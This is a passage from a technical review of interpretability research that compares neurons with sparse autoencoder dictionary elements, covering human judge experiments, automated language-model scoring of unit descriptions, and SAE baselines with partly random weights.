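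Hedging adds some of the narrower pattern to the broader element's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by changing how much the inner dictionaries count in the loss. In a small artificial example with one inner dictionary, a weight of 0.25 for that dictionary produced almost perfect elements.

For Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs used five nested dictionaries, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. They did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but not all. A single set of weights can't always balance the two faults for every pattern, because patterns differ in how often they occur together.

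### Groups of elements

Another reply is to interpret groups of elements instead of single ones. Zhang and colleagues treat a group as active only when all its members are. This solves the earlier problem of separating medium fur (length 2) from short and long fur (lengths 1 and 3). One element can be active for lengths above 1.5 and another for lengths below 2.5. Each responds to two of the three lengths, but both are active only for medium fur.

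For a finite set of inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that some group of ReLU elements can exactly pick out a pattern if and only if no weighted average of the pattern's activation vectors equals the activation vector of an input without the pattern. For example, no group could pick out "short or long fur", because medium fur is the average of the two. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a group, even when one exists.

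Zhang and colleagues found that in ReLU SAEs, a group of elements often identified a class better than any single element. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the best single element identified tench, a freshwater fish, with an F1 of 0.45, while a group of five reached 0.77. Across the 15 image and text classes, 13 had their best ReLU score with a group. But when TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK element had the best score for 12 of the 15. This is consistent with TopK elements being active in regions with more flexible shapes.

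Groups also make chance matches more likely. A dictionary of 16,384 elements has about 134 million pairs, and some will match a named pattern whether or not the network combines them. In Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found pairs whose overlap had a clear meaning. For example, the overlap between forms of "add" and sorting verbs contained "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs were active together 18 times as often as expected, but the researchers could not identify a meaning for them.

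### Patterns that people have not named

Treating patterns as sets gives three increasingly strict tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, a unit (an element or a group) detects a pattern if it is active on every input that has the pattern. It separates the pattern if it is also inactive on every other input in the data. It approximates the pattern if the match also holds, within some allowed error, for activation vectors outside the data. Element B in the table above detects "starts with S" but doesn't separate it, and elements A and C do neither.

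Zhang and colleagues applied a looser version of this approach to 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the elements active on at least 70% of the tokens that start with that letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen elements closely matched their letter. The element for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests that it responds to something like "b near the start". A rule describing this element scored 0.93 on test tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary, so a label that looks accurate on a sample can still be wrong.

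They also question the usual account of absorption. In one SAE, the element for "s" didn't activate on 682 tokens that start with the letter, and 306 of these activated an element for the fragment "st". That element was also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Across their SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing element didn't start with the relevant letter. In these cases, the two elements represent patterns that overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

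If so, an element that misses some S words might respond perfectly to a pattern that people have no name for. But the same argument applies to neurons. Zhang and colleagues note that Cammarata interprets InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron as a detector for a shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If "b near the start" counts as one pattern for a dictionary element, that shape should count as one pattern for a neuron. Counting only patterns with familiar names would rule out many dictionary elements as well as many neurons.

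## Tests with human judges

People can often recognise a pattern they have no name for, so researchers can test whether a unit is interpretable without asking anyone to describe it. They show people images that activate the unit and ask them to predict which new image will also activate it.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to find out whether synthetic images help people understand a network. An algorithm makes these images by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a unit's activation. They used the network InceptionV1, and each unit was one channel. In each trial, the participant sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that activate the unit strongly, and nine on the left that activate it least.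 In the middle are two new photographs, the query images, only one of which activates the unit strongly. The participant picks the one that matches the right-hand set. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images. With no references, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on image networks did no better than lay people. Accuracy fell to 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones.

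These results are close to the best people could hope for, because Borowski and colleagues chose the query images from the two extremes of each channel's activations. Even so, they report often being surprised that participants had identified the right image.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 online workers, using 767 randomly chosen units from nine image networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. When the references were photographs, workers were about 80% accurate for every network, and newer and larger networks did no better than InceptionV1. People can evidently learn something useful about a typical neuron from the images that activate it most strongly.

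Judges' understanding of a unit doesn't extend far beyond the images that activate it most. For two ResNets, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating query image from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people had understood well in the easier version of the task were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

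The harder test would be unfair if the images that activate a neuron moderately belonged to a separate group with its own pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of such a group, because the activations tapered off smoothly. But a neuron that responds strongly to fur and moderately to wheels could also have a smooth distribution of activations.

### What a correct answer shows

A neuron can respond to two unrelated patterns and still get a perfect score. Suppose half of its strongest images show cat faces and half show car fronts. If one of the query images shows a car, the participant only has to match it to the cars among the references. Nine randomly chosen references would lack a car only about once in 512 trials. With five unrelated patterns in equal shares, about 13% of reference sets would lack the pattern in the query image. The task therefore penalises neurons that mix many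 patterns more than those that mix two, and an accuracy of 80% isn't evidence that most neurons respond to a single pattern.

Participants can also reach the right answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references show maize and so does one of the query images, participants can reject that image without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They repeated Zimmermann and colleagues' trials for two networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which give almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50%.

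The two networks therefore have different floors, which changes their ranking. In the original study, ResNet-50 led ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%. When each network is measured from its own floor, ViT-B/32 leads by about 26 points to 23. The weakly activating images alone can produce a difference of a few points in this task. Differences between neurons and dictionary elements are also small, so comparisons between them require caution.

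### Neurons against CRAFT elements

Colin and colleagues used the task to compare the two directly, in the study whose measure of axis alignment appeared in the opening section. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of 392. They took 80 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron they produced a matching dictionary element with CRAFT, the method that applies NMF to a layer's activations:

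1. Take the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Factorise the layer's activation vectors for those images into ten elements.
3. Keep the element that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Show participants the images that activate this element, instead of those that activate the neuron.

Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary elements, never both, and completed 40 trials with a different unit each time.

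| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with semantic control | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

Participants were more accurate with dictionary elements than with neurons each time. The paper's first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), gives margins of error of about 1.5 points for each ResNet50 accuracy. Its regressions, which allow for differences between participants and between units, give p = 0.04 for the first experiment and p < 0.001 for the second. The first version also describes another ResNet50 experiment, in which synthetic images replaced four of the nine photographs on each side. Accuracy was lower overall, but still higher for elements (80.0%) than for neurons (74.1%).

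To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that participants either know the answer or guess. If guesses are right half the time, participants know the answer in 58% of trials with neurons (78.8% accuracy) and 67% of trials with dictionary elements (83.5% accuracy). If elimination raises the success rate of guesses to 60%, as it did for ResNet-50 in the later study, the figures are 47% and 59%. On either assumption, people recognise the pattern in about ten more trials per hundred with dictionary elements. That is a worthwhile improvement, but people also recognised something in about half of the trials with neurons.

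The semantic control was meant to keep participants from solving trials by elimination. For example, one neuron's weakest images made it obvious that the neuron was not a monkey detector, so participants could solve the trial without seeing what its strongest images had in common. Colin and colleagues therefore searched each unit's 400 weakest images for ten with the same mix of ImageNet labels as the strong ones. If they couldn't find ten, they used broader categories, moving up as many as three levels in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Two breeds of dog might then count as the same category.

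The control was only partly successful because many trials had to use the broader categories, where a difference in subject could still reveal the answer. With the control, the elements' lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, although a direct test of this change was not significant (p = 0.13). If elements had been ahead only because elimination was easier for them, the control should have reduced their lead.

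### A separate dictionary for each neuron

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a dictionary of the full layer. A full dictionary has to describe every kind of image with one set of elements, whereas each of theirs only had to describe 300 images that activated the same neuron and so already had something in common. For the cat-and-car neuron, it would be enough to separate the cats from the cars. The experiments show that factorisation can sort the images that most strongly activate a neuron into more coherent groups. This supports the first premise, that neurons mix patterns, at least as much as it supports the fourth, that each element of a layer's dictionary stands for one recognisable pattern.

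K-means, a simpler method, might have divided the 300 images into groups that were just as coherent, because images with similar activation vectors often look alike. Colin and colleagues compared elements only with single neurons, not with k-means clusters or random combinations of neurons, so their results don't show that people benefited from sparse directions in particular.

How Colin and colleagues chose one element out of ten also matters. They expected some of the ten to contain only noise, so a random choice would have put dictionaries at an unfair disadvantage. Choosing the element that mattered most to the network's predictions would have given dictionaries an unfair advantage over the neurons, which were not selected that way. They considered frequency of activation the least biased criterion, but it still favours the best-supported element in each small dictionary, while the neurons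 were sampled at random.

*Local vs distributed representations* also reports a test with another criterion, which selected the element that was most often the strongest across a larger set of 2,900 images. The advantage of these elements over neurons was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). In the regression, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high for them as for neurons, compared with 1.6 times for the elements in the main experiment. The effect was in the same direction both times, but the main experiment's result was close enough to the threshold that a reasonable change in method removed its significance.

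### Deeper layers and different networks

Colin and colleagues also report that the advantage of dictionary elements grows in deeper layers. In the revised paper, this rests on a significant correlation between depth and accuracy for elements and a non-significant one for neurons. But two correlations can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing reliably from each other. A standard way to compare correlations r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, each based on *n* units, is to compute

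z = (artanh r<sub>1</sub> − artanh r<sub>2</sub>) / √(2 / (n − 3)).

With 80 units, the transformed correlations must differ by about 0.32 for z to reach 1.96, the usual threshold. The reported correlations give a z of about 1.7 in one case and 1.0 in the other. This calculation is rough because it treats the neurons and elements as independent samples, although each element was derived from one of the neurons.

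The first version contains better evidence for ResNet50, because its regressions tested directly whether the gap between elements and neurons changed with depth. The gap grew significantly in all three experiments (p = 0.03, p < 0.001 and p = 0.01). In the last of the network's four blocks, it was 8.2 points without the semantic control and 17.1 points with it. Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant link between depth and accuracy for neurons in seven of their nine networks, including ResNet50, so depth may make elements easier to recognise but have little effect on how easy neurons are to recognise.

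It is less clear what people recognise in the deep layers. These layers gather information about whole classes, so an element there may respond to most pictures of fish. People could easily match such an element, but it might reveal little about how the network identifies a fish.

Which network appears more interpretable also depends on the basis. In the experiment with semantic control, ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 on elements (85.1% to 81.5%) but slightly lower on neurons (76.2% to 77.1%). ResNet50's elements are slightly less aligned with single neurons than VGG16's (see the axis-alignment scores in the opening section). Colin and colleagues argue that ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more neurons, so testing single neurons understates how interpretable the network is.

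VGG16's neurons lead by less than one point, which is within the margin of error, and the lead disappears if we use ResNet50's result without the semantic control (78.8%). We also don't know how well people could do on VGG16 by elimination alone. The explanation is plausible, since dictionaries should help most where patterns are least aligned with neurons, but two networks with similar alignment scores aren't enough to establish it.

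### Whether the network relies more on the elements

Colin and colleagues also estimated how much each unit mattered to the network's decision. In the first version, they set a unit's activation to zero on its 300 most activating images and measured how far the network's score for the class fell. Overall, the score fell significantly more for dictionary elements than for neurons, except in the first block.

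This comparison favours elements because removing one changes the activation vector much more than removing a neuron does. In a layer with 256 neurons, ten elements have to account for most of the activity of all 256, so an average element carries about as much activity as 26 neurons. We should therefore expect removing an element to have a larger effect even if it is not one of the network's own units. The revised paper's estimate, which uses gradients instead of removing the unit, has the same problem. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of activity along a random combination of neurons.

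### Ratings of units in a language model

The gap between neurons and dictionary elements was much larger when Bricken and colleagues compared them in their one-layer language model. According to *Local vs distributed representations*, one of the researchers rated 162 units, a mix of MLP neurons and SAE elements. The rater looked at examples across each unit's full range of activations, which makes it harder to miss a second pattern that activates the unit only moderately. The rater gave each unit up to 14 points, based on how confident they were in an interpretation, how well it fitted the examples and the unit's effects on the model's output, and how specific it was.

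The median SAE element scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The neuron score fits the SoLU work, in which raters at first had no clear hypothesis about most MLP neurons in a standard language model. A sizeable minority of neurons may still be easy to interpret, because the median is 0 whenever raters can form a hypothesis about fewer than half of them.

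Several differences could explain why this gap is much wider than the one in image networks. Forming a hypothesis is harder than choosing between two pictures, and a rater can't arrive at one by elimination. The SAE was trained on the whole layer, not on the examples that activated one neuron. The model was also very small. With only 512 neurons for all the patterns in ordinary text, each neuron may have had to respond to more things than a neuron in a larger model would. The study's main weakness is that its only rater was also one of its authors.

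Bricken and colleagues supplemented the ratings with automated tests that used Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude wrote a description of each unit from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The predictions correlated more strongly with the true activations for SAE elements than for neurons.

They also asked Claude to judge, from a unit's description, which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for SAE elements and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Claude had based the descriptions on text that activates the unit, so the test shows that they also contain information about the unit's effect on the output. This is better evidence than a coherent set of examples alone, but it comes from a one-layer model, where no later layers come between the MLP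 units and the output.

### Finding the odd word out

Human tests of sparse factorisation are older than SAEs. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell learned word vectors by applying sparse, non-negative factorisation to statistics about how words are used in text. To test a dimension, they took the words with the highest values on it, added a word that didn't belong, and asked people to find the intruder. The intruder is obvious if the high-scoring words share a theme.

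People picked out the word that didn't belong 92% of the time for the sparse dimensions and 46% of the time for dense dimensions from a method closely related to PCA. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time with six words in a list, the usual number in this task. The difference between sparse and dense dimensions is larger than the one Faruqui and colleagues found with a similar test three years later.

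These results support the idea that sparsity leads to dimensions people can recognise. They are not evidence against using single neurons, because the dense dimensions are not a privileged basis. An MLP neuron or a convolutional channel is a stronger baseline.

### Recent tests of vision SAEs

In 2025, Pach and colleagues compared SAE elements with neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They used a score that measures how similar a unit's activating images are to one another. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of images *i* and *j*, as measured by an image network, and r<sub>ij</sub> is the product of the unit's scaled activations on them, the score is

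Σ<sub>i<j</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>i<j</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>.

The score gives the most weight to pairs of images that both activate the unit strongly. Suppose a neuron responds equally to many pictures of cats and the same number of pictures of cars. If pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.2, the neuron scores about 0.5, because about half of the pairs are mixed. A unit for cats alone scores 0.8. A neuron with two patterns therefore scores lower, even though it could easily pass Borowski and colleagues' task.

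SAE elements scored considerably higher than neurons. Pach and colleagues also ran a large user study to check that the score agrees with human perception. But people only helped to validate the measure. The comparison between SAE elements and neurons depends on similarity as computed by an image network, which may not capture a common pattern such as the shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

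The human study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* shows how much the interpretability of dictionary elements depends on the network. Colin, Goetschalckx and their colleagues trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers, giving each SAE ten times as many elements as the layer had dimensions. Two of the transformers had been trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, trained for general use on large image collections. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three elements that mattered most to the network's prediction.

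Participants saw a synthetic image for an element, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps of where it was active in each. Some then clicked where they expected the element to be active in a new photograph. Others described the element in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

To score a click, the researchers computed *p*, the share of the new photograph's pixels that are no more active than the clicked one. If *p*<sub>μ</sub> is the corresponding share for the average activation, the score is

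s = 0.5*p* / *p*<sub>μ</sub> if *p* < *p*<sub>μ</sub>, and 0.5 + 0.5(*p* − *p*<sub>μ</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>μ</sub>) otherwise.

In a photograph where 80% of pixels have below-average activation, a click at the 95th percentile of activation scores 0.875 and a click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, which the researchers call the chance level, but uniformly random clicks on this photograph would average only 0.35.

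The table gives the median click score, multiplied by 100, and the average confidence of the people who wrote descriptions.

| Network | Training | Variance explained by the SAE | Click score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 72% | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 71% | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 73% | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 82% | 79.6 | 3.41 |
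| SigLIP | Foundation model | 90% | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 80% | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People could locate the elements of the same kind of SAE much better in some networks than in others. SigLIP had the most accurate reconstruction but one of the lowest click scores. Differences between SAE training runs had little effect. When the researchers kept only the elements with a close match in a second SAE trained from another seed, no network's median changed by more than 3.3 points.

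Networks whose elements had more concentrated activity did get higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The researchers measured concentration by applying the axis-alignment formula to the pixels of each heat map, so that an element active at a single spot scores 1. Six networks are too few to show that concentration caused the higher scores, but a small active region does give people something definite to look for.

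People's confidence was a poor guide to how interpretable the elements were. The participants who described DINOv2's elements were the most confident, but their descriptions of the same element agreed least, and DINOv2 had the lowest click score. This is a further reason to be cautious about Bricken and colleagues' ratings, because the rater's own confidence counted towards the score.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests only SAE elements in its main study, on the assumption that neurons mix patterns and SAE elements don't. In a pilot, however, the researchers collected judgements on 80 neurons of DINOv2. These neurons had an average score of 0.56, compared with a median of 0.71 for the network's SAE elements in the main study. This hints at an advantage for the dictionary, but the pilot was meant to work out how many units to test, and its score may not be on the same scale. The researchers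 also selected the main study's elements for their importance to the network's predictions, which could have made them easier or harder to recognise than a random sample.

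## Automated interpretability scores and random baselines

Tests with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports that Zimmermann and colleagues' study of 767 neurons cost $12,000. At that rate, testing the 307,200 MLP neurons of the language model GPT-2 would cost almost $5 million. Many researchers therefore use language models instead of human judges.

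### Describing a unit and predicting its activity

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard procedure for automated interpretability scoring and applied it to all of GPT-2's neurons.

1. Collect excerpts of text that strongly activate a unit, and rescale its activation on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Show some of the excerpts and their numbers to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "legal words".
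3. Give the description and some new excerpts to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the unit's activation on each token without seeing the true values.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

If a<sub>t</sub> is the true activation on token *t*, p<sub>t</sub> is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

Σ(a<sub>t</sub> − ā)(p<sub>t</sub> − p̄) / √(Σ(a<sub>t</sub> − ā)<sup>2</sup> · Σ(p<sub>t</sub> − p̄)<sup>2</sup>).

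A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they are no help in estimating the activations.

A unit can get a low score because it mixes patterns or because the explainer described it badly. In one experiment, a dictionary element was active on the pound, euro and dollar signs in prices. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign, and the element scored only 0.38. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, but that even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same models produced them.

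### How the choice of excerpts changes the score

Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on legal words, 5 on cooking words and 0 on everything else. The excerpts that activate it most contain only legal words, so the explainer writes "legal words". The simulator predicts 10 for legal words and 0 for all other words. The score depends on which 20 tokens we use to test the description.

| Source of the test tokens | Legal words | Cooking words | Other words | Score |
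|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts with the highest activations | 4 | 0 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary text | 1 | 5 | 14 | 0.66 |

A neuron that responds to two unrelated patterns gets a perfect score if the test uses only the excerpts that activate it most strongly, so researchers usually add random excerpts.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, treating each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. The paper also tested whether the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied, and found little or no evidence that they did. A description can therefore correlate with a neuron's activity but still explain poorly what the neuron does.

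### Yes-or-no tests

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use tests that need less computation and have yes-or-no answers in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a model uses the description to judge which excerpts activate the unit. In fuzzing, it receives excerpts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the unit.

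Fuzzing agrees most closely with Bills and colleagues' score. An SAE element is inactive on nearly all tokens, so predicting its activation mostly means finding the few tokens where it is active. Detection is better at checking whether a description captures context. Suppose an element is active on the word "bank", but only in texts about money, and the explainer writes "the word 'bank'". This description would do well in fuzzing because the right token is easy to find, but in detection it would wrongly predict activity for excerpts about river banks.

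Paulo and colleagues also propose a surprisal score, which measures how much a description helps a language model predict excerpts that activate the unit. A good description should help more on those excerpts than on others.

Typical results are well above guessing but far from perfect. For SAEs trained on Llama 3.2 1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Dictionaries can also rank differently depending on the test. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the innermost elements of Matryoshka SAEs had an average correlation score of 0.74, against 0.57 for the outermost, but Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the alternatives in fuzzing.

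Detection can also reward descriptions that are too broad. Suppose an element is active in 1% of excerpts, all about tax law, and the explainer writes "legal text", which fits 10% of excerpts. In a test with 50 active and 50 random inactive excerpts, the model gets all the active ones right and only about five of the inactive ones wrong. The score is about 0.95, even though nine out of ten legal excerpts don't activate the element. A harder test would use inactive excerpts that closely resemble the active ones.

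### Dictionary elements against neurons and other directions

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used Bills and colleagues' procedure to compare SAE elements with other units in Pythia-70M, a small language model. GPT-4 described each unit based on five excerpts that strongly activated it. From that description, GPT-3.5 predicted the unit's activations on five other strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. For a layer with 2,048 MLP neurons, Cunningham and colleagues trained a dictionary of the same size.

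The SAE elements scored higher on average than neurons and random directions. Cunningham and colleagues also tried PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. Neither method did better than neurons overall, although the first 30 or so PCA directions were easy to describe.

The SAE elements had an advantage because their encoder removes weak activations. To check whether this explained the result, Cunningham and colleagues applied a similar cut-off to neurons and random directions, whose scores rose slightly at most. When they removed the cut-off from the SAE elements, the elements still scored higher than neurons and random directions overall, but their descriptions became almost useless for predicting activations in random excerpts. So both the elements' directions and their cut-offs contributed to their scores.

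In the residual stream, SAE elements at first scored no higher than single coordinates. Some coordinates stay high throughout an excerpt, such as one full of numbers, so a description can predict which excerpts have high activations without predicting how activations differ between tokens. Suppose the activations are 10, 6, 10 and 6 in a strongly activating excerpt and 2, 0, 2 and 0 in a random one. A simulator that predicts 8 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second scores 0.91, although it explains none of the variation within either. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the two kinds of excerpt separately, the SAE elements scored higher than all the baselines on both.

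The scores were still low in absolute terms. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), SAE elements for the final layer of Pythia-70M averaged only about 0.15, and their advantage over PCA and ICA was clearest in earlier layers.

Chiaburu and colleagues also list Paulo and colleagues' study of millions of elements among those that found SAE elements more interpretable than neurons. Yes-or-no tests make this comparison harder to design because SAE elements are usually exactly zero, while many neurons have at least a small activation on a large share of tokens. Researchers have to decide how strong a neuron's activation must be to count as active, and this choice can change the neuron's score.

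### Automated scores for image networks

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues score a unit in an image network by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. Their main measure of similarity comes from a separate image network. To check this measure against human judgment, they used it to choose between the two query images in Zimmermann and colleagues' trials and compared its choices with the participants'. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet50 and was weaker in later layers.

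They therefore studied an early layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. SAE elements scored higher than neurons, with a best average of −0.0188 (in arbitrary units), but k-means directions scored higher still, at −0.0159. K-means also scored higher than PCA, ICA and NMF. In recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, k-means clusters were also easier to interpret than single cells.

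These results support the view that neurons are not the best axes, but they don't show that sparse sums of directions are better than simple clusters. The score may also favour k-means, because images that best match the centre of one cluster tend to have similar activation vectors, and in an early layer such images usually look alike.

Klindt and colleagues also added the activities of two neurons at a time. Most of these sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable neuron in the pair, but a sizeable share were easier. Pairing helped least when the neurons were already easy to interpret. This fits the earlier evidence that some neurons respond to one pattern on their own, while others do so only in combination with other neurons.

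### Interpretable units in untrained networks

A high score does not by itself show that a dictionary has found what a network learned, because dictionaries for untrained networks can also contain interpretable elements. Klindt and colleagues repeated their analysis on a ResNet50 with random weights and found that k-means directions were already easier to interpret than neurons. They cite a similar finding by Bricken and colleagues for language models. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers and still found interpretable elements.

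An SAE trained on a random network can learn interpretable elements because the network preserves much of the structure of its input. An untrained transformer gives every token a random vector, and each occurrence of the same token starts from that vector. An SAE could learn an element for the token "the", and a language model could describe it perfectly. The element would represent something in the activations, but not anything the network had learned in training.

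In Klindt and colleagues' experiment, training changed which patterns the units responded to. Colour was the best predictor of which images would activate a unit before training, but object class was a better predictor afterwards. Researchers therefore need to compare the content of the descriptions as well as their scores.

### Sparse autoencoders with partly random weights

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made part of the SAE random. Besides fully trained SAEs, they trained three kinds of baseline:

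- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary elements keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder and the constant offsets learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The elements can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that detect each element stay random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary elements learn.

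Their main tests used SAEs with 73,728 elements, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. To measure interpretability, they asked GPT-4o-mini to describe 200 elements of each kind, then ran a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per element. The soft-frozen version scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

They also used sparse probing, which picks the single element that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how accurately it predicts the concept. In the third test, causal editing, they replaced, for example, some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now output Japan as the city's country but still output French as its language. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active elements.

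| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one element | Probing, five elements | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by comparing the fully trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. The baseline scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72 on probing, while the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72 on editing. The best baseline was the frozen decoder for probing but the soft-frozen decoder for editing, and no single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on every test.

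### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen limit lets an element turn by up to 37 degrees. If **r** is its random starting direction and **f** is the direction of a real pattern at right angles to **r**, training can move the element to

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**f**.

This element has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the pattern. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can make a soft-frozen element far more informative about a pattern than a random direction is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given pattern has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, so soft-frozen elements can't match most patterns exactly, even though they can still carry a lot of information about them.

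When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the similarity limit to 0.95, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even with this limit, an element could reach a similarity of about 0.31 with a pattern.

The encoder matters more for automated descriptions because it decides when an element is active. It was trained in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions, so their interpretability scores aren't evidence that random detectors do as well as trained ones. The frozen-encoder version is the relevant baseline, and only about 30% of its elements scored above 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that random directions scored worse than learned ones, even with a cut-off. The two studies used different scores, but both suggest that learning the detection weights helps.

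Some of the ties are also hard to interpret. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones.

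Korznikov and colleagues' own statistics also favour the trained SAEs. On each measure, they made 30 comparisons between a fully trained SAE and a baseline, across two designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two perform equally well. However, the 30 comparisons include baselines with less favourable starting directions, which were easier to beat.

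One reply to Korznikov and colleagues is that SAEs may represent patterns through groups of elements. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five elements, and reported that the baselines remained competitive. In their table, however, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grows from about 0.03 with one element to about 0.05 with five. This gives the reply some support, but a modest gap is weak evidence that the groups match anything in the network.

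The criticism still applies to the common argument that a high score, such as 0.9, shows that the network uses an element's direction. An element that must stay close to a random direction can score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

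None of their tests includes neurons, so they don't show that neurons are as interpretable as SAE elements. But the tests do make it less clear why SAE elements score higher than neurons when the two are compared. If a soft-frozen SAE outscored neurons by almost as much as a trained one, most of the advantage would come from the encoder and having few active elements, rather than from finding the right dictionary.

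### Disagreement between measures for vision SAEs

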